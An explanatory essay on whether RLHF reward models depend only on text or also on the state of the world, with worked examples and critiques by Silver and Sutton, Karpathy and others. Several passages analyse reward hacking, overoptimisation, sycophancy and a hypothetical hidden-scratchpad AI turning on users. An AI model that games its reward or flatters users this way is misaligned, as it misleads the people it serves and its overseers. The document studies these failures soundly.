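# Do RLHF reward models score only text, or also the state of the world?

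## How a reward model is trained and what it is given

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements about which of several responses is better. Developers use it where nobody can write down a formula for what they want. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of humour. A user may want a funny reply, but no one has a criterion a computer could use to measure how funny a reply is. People can still pick the better of two jokes. RLHF collects many such choices, trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them, and then trains the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

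That second network is the reward model. It takes a prompt x (the text given to the language model) and a response y (the text the model writes in return) and returns one number, r(x, y). Critics object that this function has no term for w, the state of the world, meaning the facts that determine whether a response is true or does any good. Their objection conflates claims about what the network receives, what it has learned and what its raters respond to. Judging any of these claims requires some knowledge of how reward models work.

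### From comparisons to a score

RLHF starts from a model that has already been trained in two rounds. In the first, a developer trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In the second, the developer trains it on example prompts with good responses, which teaches it to answer. Without the second round, a model asked about the capital of France may carry on with questions about Germany and Italy (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The resulting model is the starting version of the policy, which in reinforcement learning means a rule for choosing actions, in this case responses.

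The standard early example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT using nearly the same method. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as raters. A rater saw one prompt with four to nine responses and ranked them. A ranking of K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 to 36 per prompt. The team gathered rankings for about 33,000 prompts. It asked raters to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted and to consider truthfulness and possible harm. Raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. At first, raters also had to mark outputs as potentially harmful, but the team dropped that question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text.

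Each comparison enters the dataset as a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. To turn such records into scores, developers use a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every item has a hidden strength and that the chance of one item beating another depends on the difference between them. In RLHF the reward model's scores play the part of the strengths:

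P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss over the whole dataset:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose a visitor asks which bus goes from the station to the museum. One response recommends the number 12, the other the number 40, and the rater prefers the first. The reward model, partway through its training, scores them 2.0 and 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The predicted probability of the rater's choice is therefore σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the rater had preferred the number 40, the predicted probability would have been 0.18 and the loss about 1.70. The size of the loss's gradient with respect to the gap is proportional to one minus the predicted probability of the rater's choice,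 so it would be more than four times as large for the unexpected choice as for the expected one.

Only the gap matters. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would fit the rater's choice exactly as well, and Cai (2025), in *One Framework to Rule Them All*, notes that one can add any quantity that depends on the prompt alone without changing the predicted preferences or the best policy. A score of 2.0 therefore does not measure an amount of truth or usefulness. It has meaning only beside the scores of other responses to the same prompt. (Ouyang and colleagues fixed an arbitrary zero by shifting the scores until their contractors' own written responses averaged 0.)

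Neither formula includes the bus itself. Even if the rater knew the route, the dataset records only a preference for one piece of text over another, just as it would if the rater had guessed correctly.

### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model is trained, it takes the place of the human raters. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Ouyang and colleagues ran this stage on 31,000 prompts without any human labels, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). A developer can later collect new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and repeat the cycle, although most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from models that had not yet been trained this way.

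The danger at this stage is that the reward model is only an estimate, fitted to the kind of text its raters happened to compare. A policy under strong pressure to raise its score will drift towards responses that the reward model overrates, a failure that researchers call overoptimization. To restrain it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

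Here π(y | x) is the probability the current policy gives to response y, π_ref(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's own responses, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

If β = 0.1 and training has made the number 12 answer ten times as likely as it was at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23, and the net reward falls from 2.0 to 1.77. If the answer has become a million times as likely, the penalty is about 1.38 and the net reward is 0.62. The penalty can therefore limit how far a mistaken score shifts the policy, but it cannot detect the mistake, because it too depends only on the text and the probabilities that two networks assign to it.

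### What the network receives

A reward model is usually a language model modified to output a single number instead of predicting the next token. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer of their fine-tuned model, which produces the next-token prediction, and trained the model to output a number. They used only 6-billion-parameter reward models, even though their largest policy had 175 billion parameters, partly to save computing and partly because training at the larger size could be unstable.

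Lambert prints short working code for such a network. Its only inputs are a list of numbers that stand for the tokens of the prompt and response, and a mask that marks which positions hold real text and which hold padding. The language model turns the tokens into a vector of numbers at each position. The code keeps the vector at the last real token, multiplies each entry by a learned weight, and adds up the results and a constant to get r(x, y). For a vector of 4,096 entries, this output layer has 4,096 weights and one constant. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise defines the reward model as a network that maps a pair of input and output token sequences to a scalar.

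The prompt can hold more than the user's question. A fixed pattern of markers (the chat template) joins the user's messages to the response and to any instructions from the developer, which Lambert says commonly include the date and time. A developer could also paste in the bus timetable, and the score could then depend on it. Without the timetable, the network has only the remaining text and whatever its weights retain from pretraining and from the raters' choices. If the bus company then renumbers its routes overnight, the response still scores 2.0 the next morning because the input tokens are the same.

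### One choice, one reward

Standard reinforcement learning includes the state of the world in its formalism, usually a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function and a distribution of starting states. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat that must keep a room at 70°F. The state is the room's temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off, after which the room warms or cools according to physics that the thermostat does not control. The thermostat earns a reward of 1 at each step when the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. If a bad rule lets the room get too cold, the rewards stop.

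RLHF began with agents acting in an environment. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues used people's choices between clips of behaviour to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots. People supplied the reward, while the game or simulator supplied the states and transitions. When researchers applied the method to language models, they removed the transitions. The prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the response to one doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

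This is why the literature calls single-turn RLHF a contextual bandit. The name comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit, where each pull is a separate gamble. The "context" is whatever the learner observes before choosing, in this case the prompt. Cai states that a reinforcement learning problem reduces to a contextual bandit when actions have no effect on the next state. Ouyang and colleagues call their own setup a bandit; it presents a random customer prompt, accepts a response, returns the reward model's score and ends the episode. In the bus example, a fuller decision process would go on to a state in which the visitor has boarded the number 12 and either is or is not at the museum, whereas the training loop goes on to somebody else's prompt.

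The same text can also be described token by token. Chaudhari and colleagues treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. The first state is the prompt, and each new state is the previous text with the chosen token added to the end, so the transition is deterministic. This description is useful because a language model produces its output one token at a time, and algorithms such as PPO adjust the probabilities of individual tokens.

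| | Thermostat | RLHF, whole response | RLHF, token by token |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Room temperature | Prompt | Prompt plus the tokens so far |
| Action | Heater on or off | Entire response | Next token |
| What follows | The room warms or cools | The episode ends | The token joins the text |
| Reward | At each step, from the temperature | One score from the reward model | The same score, after the last token |

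The two descriptions of RLHF agree on what the policy should maximise. Reinforcement learning normally discounts later rewards by a factor γ below 1, but RLHF implementations usually set γ to 1, so a single score at the end counts in full for every token before it. In the token-level account, a "state" is a stretch of text, so a process can pass through hundreds of states, none of which includes the museum or the bus.

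Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, model language generation as a partially observable decision process, in which the policy observes only a history of tokens and the underlying state may contain more. In their account, however, the reward model scores the finished sequence, with no discounting and no further actions, and they too conclude that RLHF treats the problem as a contextual bandit. Multi-turn conversations can restore a longer horizon, since a user's reply depends on what the model has just written, but the single-turn form remains standard.

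### Variants in use by 2026

One popular method does without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, rests on a fact about the penalised objective above: for any reward function, one can write down the policy that maximises it, and can therefore also work backwards from a policy to the reward it would maximise. Up to a term that depends only on the prompt, that reward is β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). Putting it into the Bradley–Terry loss makes the prompt term cancel and leaves a loss on the policy itself:

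loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] − β log[π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)] )

DPO trains on the same triples of prompt, chosen response and rejected response, but without a separate reward model. Cai argues that the real reward in DPO is +1 for the chosen response and −1 for the rejected one, rather than the log ratio, as is often assumed. The inputs are the same under either interpretation.

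Other variants replace the human rater with a language model. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed in 2022, the model compares responses using a fixed list of written principles. A widely used template for AI raters, which Lambert reproduces, contains instructions to weigh helpfulness, accuracy and depth among other qualities, to ignore the length and order of the answers, and to end by choosing one answer or declaring a tie. The template has slots for the question and the two answers but none for reference material, so the AI rater must judge accuracy from what it learned in training.

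A rubric divides the judgement of a response into separate criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) writes the reward as a weighted sum, r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s(c_k, x, y), where c_k is a criterion in plain language, w_k is its weight and s is the response's score on that criterion. If a response meets criteria with weights 5 and 1 and fails one with weight 3, it earns 6 points out of 9. The criteria can be specific to a prompt. In *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model read each query together with seven ranked responses and wrote three to five weighted criteria, which stayed fixed throughout training. Another language model often does the scoring. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, Qwen3-235B-A22B applied the rubrics to long research reports. A criterion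 can be whether the answer gives the right bus, but the scorer still receives only text unless it is a program that runs a test. Rewards from such programs belong to a different family.

Some developers now let the reward model reason in writing before it gives a score. Lambert, citing work from 2024 and 2025, finds that these generative reward models tend to do worse on benchmarks than ordinary ones. DeepSeek nevertheless used the approach for a flagship model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company stopped using conventional scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. Instead, the policy network itself evaluates responses using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this gives robust scores and needs little human annotation, though it is assessing its own method. Reasoning does give a network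 more chance to use what it learned in training. It can recall the museum's address and work out that the number 40 runs the other way, but it would still miss last night's renumbering unless the new timetable was in the prompt.

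## What the claim says, and when a missing world state costs anything

The renumbered bus seems to prove the critics right, because the route changes overnight while the text and its score stay the same. Critics often say that the state of the world is not an argument of the reward function. "Argument" can mean an input, as in mathematics and programming, where the arguments of r(x, y) are x and y, or it can mean a claim about how things are, put forward with reasons, as in ordinary speech. A function can have many claims about the world built into it even if the world is not one of its inputs.

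A printed tide table is such a function. It takes a date and an hour and returns a depth of water, without taking the current state of the sea as an input. It still contains a good deal of information about the sea, because hydrographers calculated it from long records of the water level in that harbour. Sailors can rely on it on most days, but it is wrong during a storm surge because it doesn't take the wind into account.

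### Three claims that come apart

Reward models learn to score text from people's choices rather than from direct measurements of the world, so the remark that a reward model "only sees text" can mean three different things. The input claim is that the reward function receives no information about the world beyond the text it scores. The content claim is that the trained reward model has no knowledge of the world that affects its scores. The feedback claim is that raters' choices do not depend on what is true or on what happens afterwards. None of these claims implies another, because each could be true of some system while the other two are false.

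Suppose an ordinary reward model is built from a pretrained language model and trained on the choices of raters who looked up every answer in an atlas. For a question about the capital of Australia, it scores "Canberra" above "Sydney". The input claim is true because the network received only two pieces of text. The content claim is false because pretraining and the raters' choices shaped the weights so that the right city scores higher. The feedback claim is false because the raters checked the answers in an atlas.

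For the content claim, imagine a developer who wants to reward correct reports of the outdoor temperature. The developer gives a small network with no pretraining two inputs, the number in the response and a thermometer reading. Raters who can see the thermometer prefer whichever response is closer to its reading, and the network learns to compare the two numbers. Its weights contain nothing about weather, and if it were connected to a bathroom scale, it would score reports of people's weight the same way. The content claim is therefore true of this network. The input claim is false because the network receives the thermometer reading, and the feedback claim is false because the raters could see it too.

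The feedback claim can also be true on its own. Suppose raters compare answers to the question of who composed a piece of music, and always pick the more famous name without listening. The reward model receives the recording as well as the text, so the input claim is false. The model starts from a pretrained language model and learns to score famous names highly. That takes some knowledge of who is famous, so the content claim is false too. But the feedback claim is true, because the raters would have made the same choices whoever had written the piece. Training therefore does not push the network to use the recording.

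In practice, RLHF rarely fits the feedback claim this neatly. A contributor to the online discussion *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment?* describes RLHF as hiring crowdworkers and having them think about the task for a few seconds. (Outer alignment is the problem of giving an AI system a training objective that matches what its developers want.) If this description is accurate, the raters' choices depend less on the truth, but they still partly depend on it, since a rater who already knows the capital of Australia can recognize the right answer in a few seconds.

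The essay *Where do you get your capabilities from?* argues that if ChatGPT suggested something harmful, raters would recognize the harm by reasoning about the suggestion, not by trying it. Raters choose before anyone acts on the suggestion, so their choices can't depend on what happens afterwards, but they can depend on facts about the world. For example, a rater who knows that bleach and ammonia give off a toxic gas when mixed will reject a cleaning tip that combines them.

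The content claim is also harder to defend than it looks. Chaudhari and colleagues note that a reward encodes the task as well as people's preferences. The same prompt and response deserve one score if the task was to summarise and another if it was to expand. When neither text specifies the task, that information has to come from training and be stored in the weights.

### What any reward reads

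The input claim is true of r(x, y) by definition, but how much it excludes depends on what the developer puts into x. Besides a pasted timetable, a prompt can contain search results, a program's output, or an earlier conversation in which the user complains that the number 12 never came. Each of these gives the reward model a record of the world, though the record may be incomplete or out of date.

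Most other rewards are also computed only from records. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) compares the inputs that reward models have taken in different fields. Christiano and colleagues trained reward models for simulated robots on the true state, which a simulator stores as a list of numbers, but used images of the screen for Atari games. According to the survey, images make a reward harder to learn because they show only part of the state, and the latest image alone may not determine the reward. The usual remedy is to supply several frames in a row. One frame of a tennis game shows where the ball is, and a few frames also show which way it is moving. For language models the input is text, and some systems combine text with vision.

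In that list, the reward model received the state itself only for the simulated robots. Outside a simulator, a reward has to rely on some instrument. In the textbook example, a thermostat's reward depends on the temperature of the room, but a real thermostat uses a sensor, and if that sensor hangs above a radiator, the reward depends on the warm air there.

Rewards for language models vary in the same way. *Four LLM loss functions, four flavors of LLM misalignment*, a post from 2026, lists what each kind of training rewards: a person's approval in RLHF, another language model's approval in training from AI feedback, and, where an automatic checker exists, passing its check, such as whether the code compiles, the tests pass or the output matches an answer key. The checker may well be the least susceptible to flattery, but it doesn't measure everything the developer cares about. A test suite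 covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and an answer key is a text that somebody wrote earlier and may have got wrong. The post warns that training against a checker can produce a model that will do anything to make the check pass.

*Where do you get your capabilities from?* instead distinguishes the RLHF used for ChatGPT from a form in which developers connect the AI system to reality, or to a model of it, so that a non-human process works out the consequences and people only choose the target. On this account, the important difference is between judging actions and judging outcomes. That difference is real, and human raters judged the Atari agents of 2017 by outcomes. But they judged from short clips, so they too worked from a recording.

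The absence of w from r(x, y) cannot by itself make RLHF worse than other methods, because almost every method has the same gap somewhere. A better test is how much value a policy loses when its reward depends on a reading of the state instead of the state itself. We can work that out with ordinary expected-value reasoning.

### When an average is enough

Let u(w, x, y) be the true value of giving response y to prompt x when the world is in state w. The policy sees only x and chooses y with probability π(y | x). For a given prompt, the value it can expect to deliver is

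V(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · Σ_w p(w | x, y) · u(w, x, y)

where p(w | x, y) is the probability of each state of the world, given the prompt and the response. The inner sum runs over all the states, so its result depends on x and y alone. Write it as

ū(x, y) = Σ_w p(w | x, y) · u(w, x, y)

and the expected value becomes

V(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · ū(x, y)

The expression no longer contains the state w. If the reward model returns r(x, y) = ū(x, y), the average reward equals the true expected value for every policy that sees only x, so the same policies maximise both. Adding the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't change this, because the penalty does not contain w either. A correct reward on text alone is therefore as good as one that also scores the state for finding the best policy, provided that the policy sees only x.

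The same holds when the response changes the world. If a visitor reads "take the number 12" and boards the number 12, w must stand for the resulting state, and p(w | x, y) is the probability of each such state if the model gives that response. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the main appeal of the bandit description is that the learner need not explore how the environment behaves, where the environment is the growing text. Visitors are less predictable than the text, but a single-turn reward can average over their behaviour. If the conversation continues, the average must also cover the later turns, including the model's own replies.

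As an example of the formula, a customer asks in the evening whether a shop is open, which it is on 70% of such evenings. A correct statement is worth +1 to the customer and a wrong one −1. "Please phone first" is worth 0.3 whether or not the shop is open, since it is safe but a nuisance.

| Response | Value if open (probability 0.7) | Value if closed (probability 0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
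| "It is open" | +1 | −1 | 0.4 |
| "It is closed" | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| "Please phone first" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A reward model that returns the last column trains the policy to answer "open", for a reward of 0.4. If a camera pointed at the shop's door determined the reward instead, that answer would get +1 on seven evenings out of ten and −1 on the other three. Each reward would then depend on whether the shop was open that evening, but the average would still be 0.4 and "open" would still be the best response. The policy would still mislead three customers in ten, and no reward can fix this, because the policy lacks information about whether the shop is open that evening.

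Chaudhari and colleagues object to giving each pair of texts a single fixed score. They would prefer a distribution of scores, partly because feedback comes from different people and partly because each person's preferences vary with unobserved factors. When the variation comes from the state of the world, a policy that maximises expected value needs only the mean, and a developer who fears rare disasters can give them more weight in u. The objection is stronger when raters want different things. As Chaudhari and colleagues observe, an average over people with conflicting wishes can match no one's preferences, and this would be true even if everyone knew all the facts.

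### When the policy knows more than the reward model

The derivation assumed that the policy has only x. Suppose instead that the policy can check the shop's live status page, which is always right, before it answers, while the reward model still receives only the question and the final answer. The scores stay at 0.4, −0.4 and 0.3. The policy scores highest by saying "open" every evening, which is still worth 0.4 to the customers. Reporting what the page shows would have been worth 1.0.

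Training would push the policy away from reporting what the page says. Always reporting it faithfully would earn an average score of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.16, which is less than the policy would get for telling everyone to phone.

In general, let z be whatever the policy sees beyond the prompt, and let ū(x, z, y) be the average value of a response given z as well. The best that a policy can achieve, and the best that it can achieve when it must give the same response whatever z turns out to be, are

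with z: Σ_z p(z | x) · max_y ū(x, z, y)

without z: max_y Σ_z p(z | x) · ū(x, z, y)

Decision theorists call this difference the value of information. It is never negative, and in the shop example it is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. It is zero when the same response is best for every value of z. If the customer had asked for the shop's address, and the page had shown only whether the shop was open, hiding the page from the reward model would have lost no value.

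Adding the text of the status page to the reward model's input fixes this. The reward model can then give +1 to an answer that matches the page and −1 to one that contradicts it, and the policy earns 1.0. The input claim remains true, since the reward model still receives only text. Even if the page were right only nine times in ten, a policy that followed it would earn 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a reward model that could read the same page would teach the policy to follow it. Adding a camera on the door would not raise that reward, because the policy would still have only the page to go on. To score responses correctly, a reward model needs access to what the policy observes and correct averages over what the policy can't observe. Some newer reward models run such lookups themselves.

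Collecting fresh ratings is a weaker remedy. Suppose the policy reports the page faithfully and raters go to the shop to check. They find every answer true, whether "open" or "closed", so a reward model that doesn't get the page as input learns to give both answers +1. The policy could then return to saying "open" every evening without lowering its score, at least until the next round of ratings. This is possible because p(w | x, y) now depends on how the policy came to write the response, which cannot be determined from the response alone.

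Even when a chatbot answers from memory, its reward model may lack information that the policy has. InstructGPT's largest policy was many times the size of its reward model, and the larger network may retain facts that the smaller one lacks. The gap is much easier to create in systems that search and run programs, because a developer need only score the final message and leave out the work that led to it. A commenter on the post *DPO/PPO-RLHF on LLMs incentivizes sycophancy, exaggeration* imagines an extreme case, an AI system that brainstorms opaquely for six hours with a giant hidden scratchpad and a cached copy of the internet, and then prints one message. The commenter worries that such a system might turn on its users without warning. Its raters would also be in the same position as the reward model that never sees the status page.

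### When raters get the average wrong

A reward model can also fail when the policy has no private information. Suppose the shop is now open on only 60% of evenings, but the raters believe it is open on 90%. They value "open" at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but its true average value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 for advising a call. A reward model that reproduces the raters' judgement perfectly will rank "open" first, and a policy that follows it will send four in ten customers to a closed shop.

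Such a reward model has the right form but averages over the wrong probabilities:

r(x, y) = Σ_w q(w | x, y) · u(w, x, y)

Here q, the rater's belief about the world, replaces the true distribution p. The belief can be wrong because the rater is misinformed or sees only part of the evidence. Researchers have since developed a formal theory of the partial-evidence case. A belief can also go out of date. In the bus example, the raters may have been right about the number 12 on the day they chose it.

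*DPO/PPO-RLHF on LLMs incentivizes sycophancy, exaggeration* uses almost the same formula to describe what RLHF rewards. In its version, the policy maximises the utility that raters assign to outcomes as they understand them, averaged over raters and their queries. The post concludes that this favours outputs that look better than they are. One reader comments that the reward model may also predict the raters' choices wrongly. A reply in the thread says this makes matters worse, because it adds another layer of judgement between the policy and the causal structure of reality.

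Some standard definitions hide the problem. Chaudhari and colleagues measure a language model's performance by the oracular reward, an ideal function of prompt and response that is supposed to govern the raters' feedback. They treat it as the gold standard for both training and evaluation. But if the raters believe that the shop is open on 90% of evenings, this function gives "open" a score of 0.8, and a policy that always says "open" counts as perfectly aligned under this definition. Detecting the mistake requires comparing the policy's answers with u, which takes information about the shop.

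Optimisation makes the mistake more frequent. Suppose the starting model outputs "open" half the time and "please phone first" the other half, and the penalty strength β is 0.1. The policy that maximises the penalised reward multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by e^(score gap/β). The raters score "open" 0.5 higher, so the factor is e^5, or about 148, and the policy outputs "open" 99% of the time. Its average score rises from 0.55 to 0.80, while its true value falls from 0.25 to 0.20. With the correct averages, "open" would score 0.1 lower than "please phone first", the policy would output "open" only 27% of the time, and its true value would rise to about 0.27.

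*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a general condition for this kind of drift. Sycophancy is the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it conflicts with the facts. The direction of the drift depends on the covariance, measured on the starting model's own responses, between endorsing the user's belief and receiving a high learned reward. Roughly, the model drifts toward sycophancy if responses that endorse the belief score higher on average than those that do not. If the customer had written "it's open now, isn't it?", the mistaken raters' scores would meet this condition, with 0.8 for agreeing and 0.3 for advising a call. Whether the shop is open affects the condition only through the learned reward.

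Comparisons can rank responses wrongly by average value even when every rater knows the truth. If the shop is open on 60% of evenings and each rater checks it before choosing between "open" and "please phone first", raters will correctly choose "open" on 60% of evenings and "please phone first" on the other 40%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices scores "open" higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, although "open" has the lower average value. The choices record which response was better that evening but not by how much. "Open" is better by 0.7 when it is correct and worse by 1.3 when it is wrong. Raters who knew only that the shop is open on 60% of evenings would have ranked the two responses correctly.

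This distortion arises because the raters had information the reward model lacked, and it disappears if both are given the status page. Where that is impossible, raters could give numerical ratings, which preserve the size of each difference. Chaudhari and colleagues expect ratings to take more effort than comparisons and to be less consistent.

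## The case that judged responses leave the world out

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 paper by David Silver and Richard Sutton, gives the fullest statement of the critique and argues for rewards from sources other than human judgement. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, and Sutton, a Turing Award winner, co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They object that an expert rates a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, or a scientific agent's proposed experiment before anyone has run it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement". They say that such a reward is not directly grounded in reality and usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the policy, which cannot discover better strategies that its raters underappreciate.

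This is half of the feedback claim. Silver and Sutton hold that raters' choices do not depend on what happens afterwards, but not that the choices ignore what is true. They argue that human knowledge limits performance, so that knowledge must affect the reward. They therefore implicitly reject the content claim.

### Where the ceiling is

Silver and Sutton argue for the ceiling with a thought experiment. An agent trained on human thoughts and expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical problems by spirits in things. An agent from 1,000 years ago might have appealed to God, and one from 300 years ago to Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Without that contact with the world, an agent would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge.

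The Newtonian case also shows that a reward based on raters' judgments can contain a great deal of information about the world. Raters in 1725 would have preferred Newtonian answers about falling stones and the orbits of planets, and nearly all of those answers would have been right. But their reward could not have corrected errors that everyone shared.

Errors that raters do not share are less of a problem. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time, so a reward model fitted to many people's choices can be more accurate than any of them. Adding raters does not correct a mistake they all make. Suppose a health assistant can recommend a familiar evening routine, which adds 10 minutes of sleep on average, or an unfamiliar one, which adds 20. If every rater expects the familiar routine to work better, adding more raters will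 only make the reward model more certain to favor the worse routine.

A reward from measured sleep has the opposite problem, because it is noisy at first and improves with more data. If the effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 60 minutes, and 25 users try each routine, the standard error of the comparison is about 17 minutes, which is larger than the true difference of 10 minutes. With 2,500 users for each routine, the standard error falls to 1.7 minutes, and the difference is easy to detect. This works only if the assistant assigns the routines at random, or nearly so, and recommends the unfamiliar one often enough to measure its effect.

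### Rewards from consequences

Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards instead. A health assistant's reward could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels, and a language tutor's could come from exam results. An agent working on global warming could be rewarded based on measured carbon dioxide, and one looking for stronger materials based on tensile strength in a simulator. The last example stretches the definition, because the people who wrote the simulator built in their beliefs about materials.

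Silver and Sutton count human feedback as grounded when the person giving it has experienced the consequence, as when a user reports whether a cake was tasty, how tiring the exercise was or how much a headache hurts. An expert's approval of the cake recipe in advance doesn't count, because the expert hasn't tasted the result. They also list "likes" as grounded signals, although a like can reward flattery as easily as a rater's choice can.

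Users would also decide what the signals are for. Silver and Sutton sketch a design in which a neural network receives the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment and returns a single number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the network over time, so a small amount of human feedback guides a large amount of learning from measurements. A blog essay of August 2026, *Experience Is More Than Reward*, objects that Silver and Sutton never explain how this would work, including which signal should take priority when two conflict. This is a real gap, because a punishing training plan may increase steps but reduce sleep, and no sensor measures how many steps an hour of sleep is worth. If the user's satisfaction settles the question, a human judgement again determines the reward, though the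 person making it has at least experienced the results.

Silver and Sutton concede that nothing guarantees perfect alignment, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has replied that their proposal leaves the central safety problem unsolved. Silver also has a commercial interest in the idea because he now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a London company. Its investors Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the company is building a system to discover all knowledge through its own experience.

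### The vibe check

Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, made a blunter case in an August 2024 post called *RLHF is just barely RL*. DeepMind trained AlphaGo on whether it won its games, and Karpathy asked what would have happened if DeepMind had used RLHF instead. Raters would choose which of two Go positions they liked better. After perhaps 100,000 such comparisons, a reward model would imitate their "vibe check", and the program would learn to play moves that led to positions the reward model scored highly.

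Karpathy expected the vibes to be a possible source of error, since people might like a position that doesn't lead to a win. He thought overoptimization was a much worse problem, because the program would soon find strange positions that happened to score highly. He reported the same problem in language models. After long training, they may answer prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model gives that text an excellent score. Developers can add such examples to the training data, but the policy finds others, so they stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

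Karpathy's Go example counts against the view that reward models fail because they don't receive the state of the world. The entire state of a Go game consists of the board, whose turn it is, and a little of the game's history. His imaginary reward model receives practically all of this and still fails. It fails because of what the raters know about Go and how a network behaves on positions unlike those in its training data. The second weakness would remain if developers trained the reward model on measured results instead of opinions, because that network too would have seen only some positions.

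Judging a position before the end of the game cannot be the problem either, because reinforcement learning has long done this with value functions, which estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation. AlphaGo's value function was a network that assessed unfinished games, and its developers trained it on which side went on to win. Silver and Sutton remark that RLHF replaced value functions with human experts. A rater's estimate of a response plays a similar role, but in ordinary RLHF no outcome is ever used to correct it, and this is the part of the critique that applies to RLHF in particular.

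Karpathy holds a moderate form of the feedback claim, that raters reward what looks good to them, which is only a proxy for solving the problem. He rejects the content claim outright. He writes that a reward model strong enough to detect when a language model makes things up can penalise it and train it to avoid stating facts it is uncertain about. He also points out that most people would struggle to write a good poem about paperclips but can pick the best of several. Training on their choices can therefore make a policy write better than its raters, though only up to the quality they can recognise.

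One of Karpathy's statements is now out of date. He wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. Five months later DeepSeek released R1, a model that learned to reason largely from rewards for answers that passed automatic checks. By June 2026 *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* described as normal a pipeline in which a verifier, such as a check on a mathematical answer, replaces the reward model while the optimisation stage stays the same. Lambert's teaching material has changed too. RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* repeats Yann LeCun's comparison of machine learning to a cake with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top, but adds that with agents, reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of computing than that comparison implies.

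The statement no longer holds for mathematics and much of programming. Karpathy asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarising an article, answering a vague question about a software installation, telling a joke or rewriting Java code in Python. A developer can test the rewritten code by running both programs on the same inputs, but jokes and summaries still depend on somebody's judgement. Lambert's *Lecture 8* introduces preference data with a similar case, two models' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Karpathy has since become more sceptical of reinforcement learning for language models in general. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning for LLM training*, he now wants large and varied collections of environments in which models can make decisions and test how well those decisions work.

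### Whether RLHF is real reinforcement learning

Some critics object to the training setup as a whole. The notes *Why RLHF is not True RL* (2025) summarise a January 2025 essay by Atlas Wang, in which he stresses the short time horizon. Wang argues that a model trained this way relies on "surface-level feedback for one-step text generation" and has no lasting aim, so people will find it hard to delegate open-ended tasks to it and it may miss innovations. "Surface-level" comes close to the claim that reward models take only text as input. The objection to one-step training is separate, because a reward for a single response can reflect effects that arrive months later if the rater estimates them well.

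Wang also credits immediate feedback with making models more transparent than a hidden long-term objective would, and he wants policymakers to recognise that such models cannot plan or deceive on their own in pursuit of hidden goals. That conclusion does not follow from immediate feedback, because the horizon of the training reward does not limit what a policy can write. One response can contain a ten-step plan, and a rater who likes thorough plans will reward planning. A response that misleads the rater also earns its reward in a single step.

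*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) makes a related but more technical argument. It examines the token-by-token decision process, in which the state is just the text so far, and concludes that this process is degenerate and does not really need the machinery of reinforcement learning. However, the paper is about the kind of training behind R1, whose rewards came from checking answers. Training can therefore reward truth even if it does not need that machinery, so whether RLHF is really reinforcement learning is mostly a separate question from how much its rewards depend on the world.

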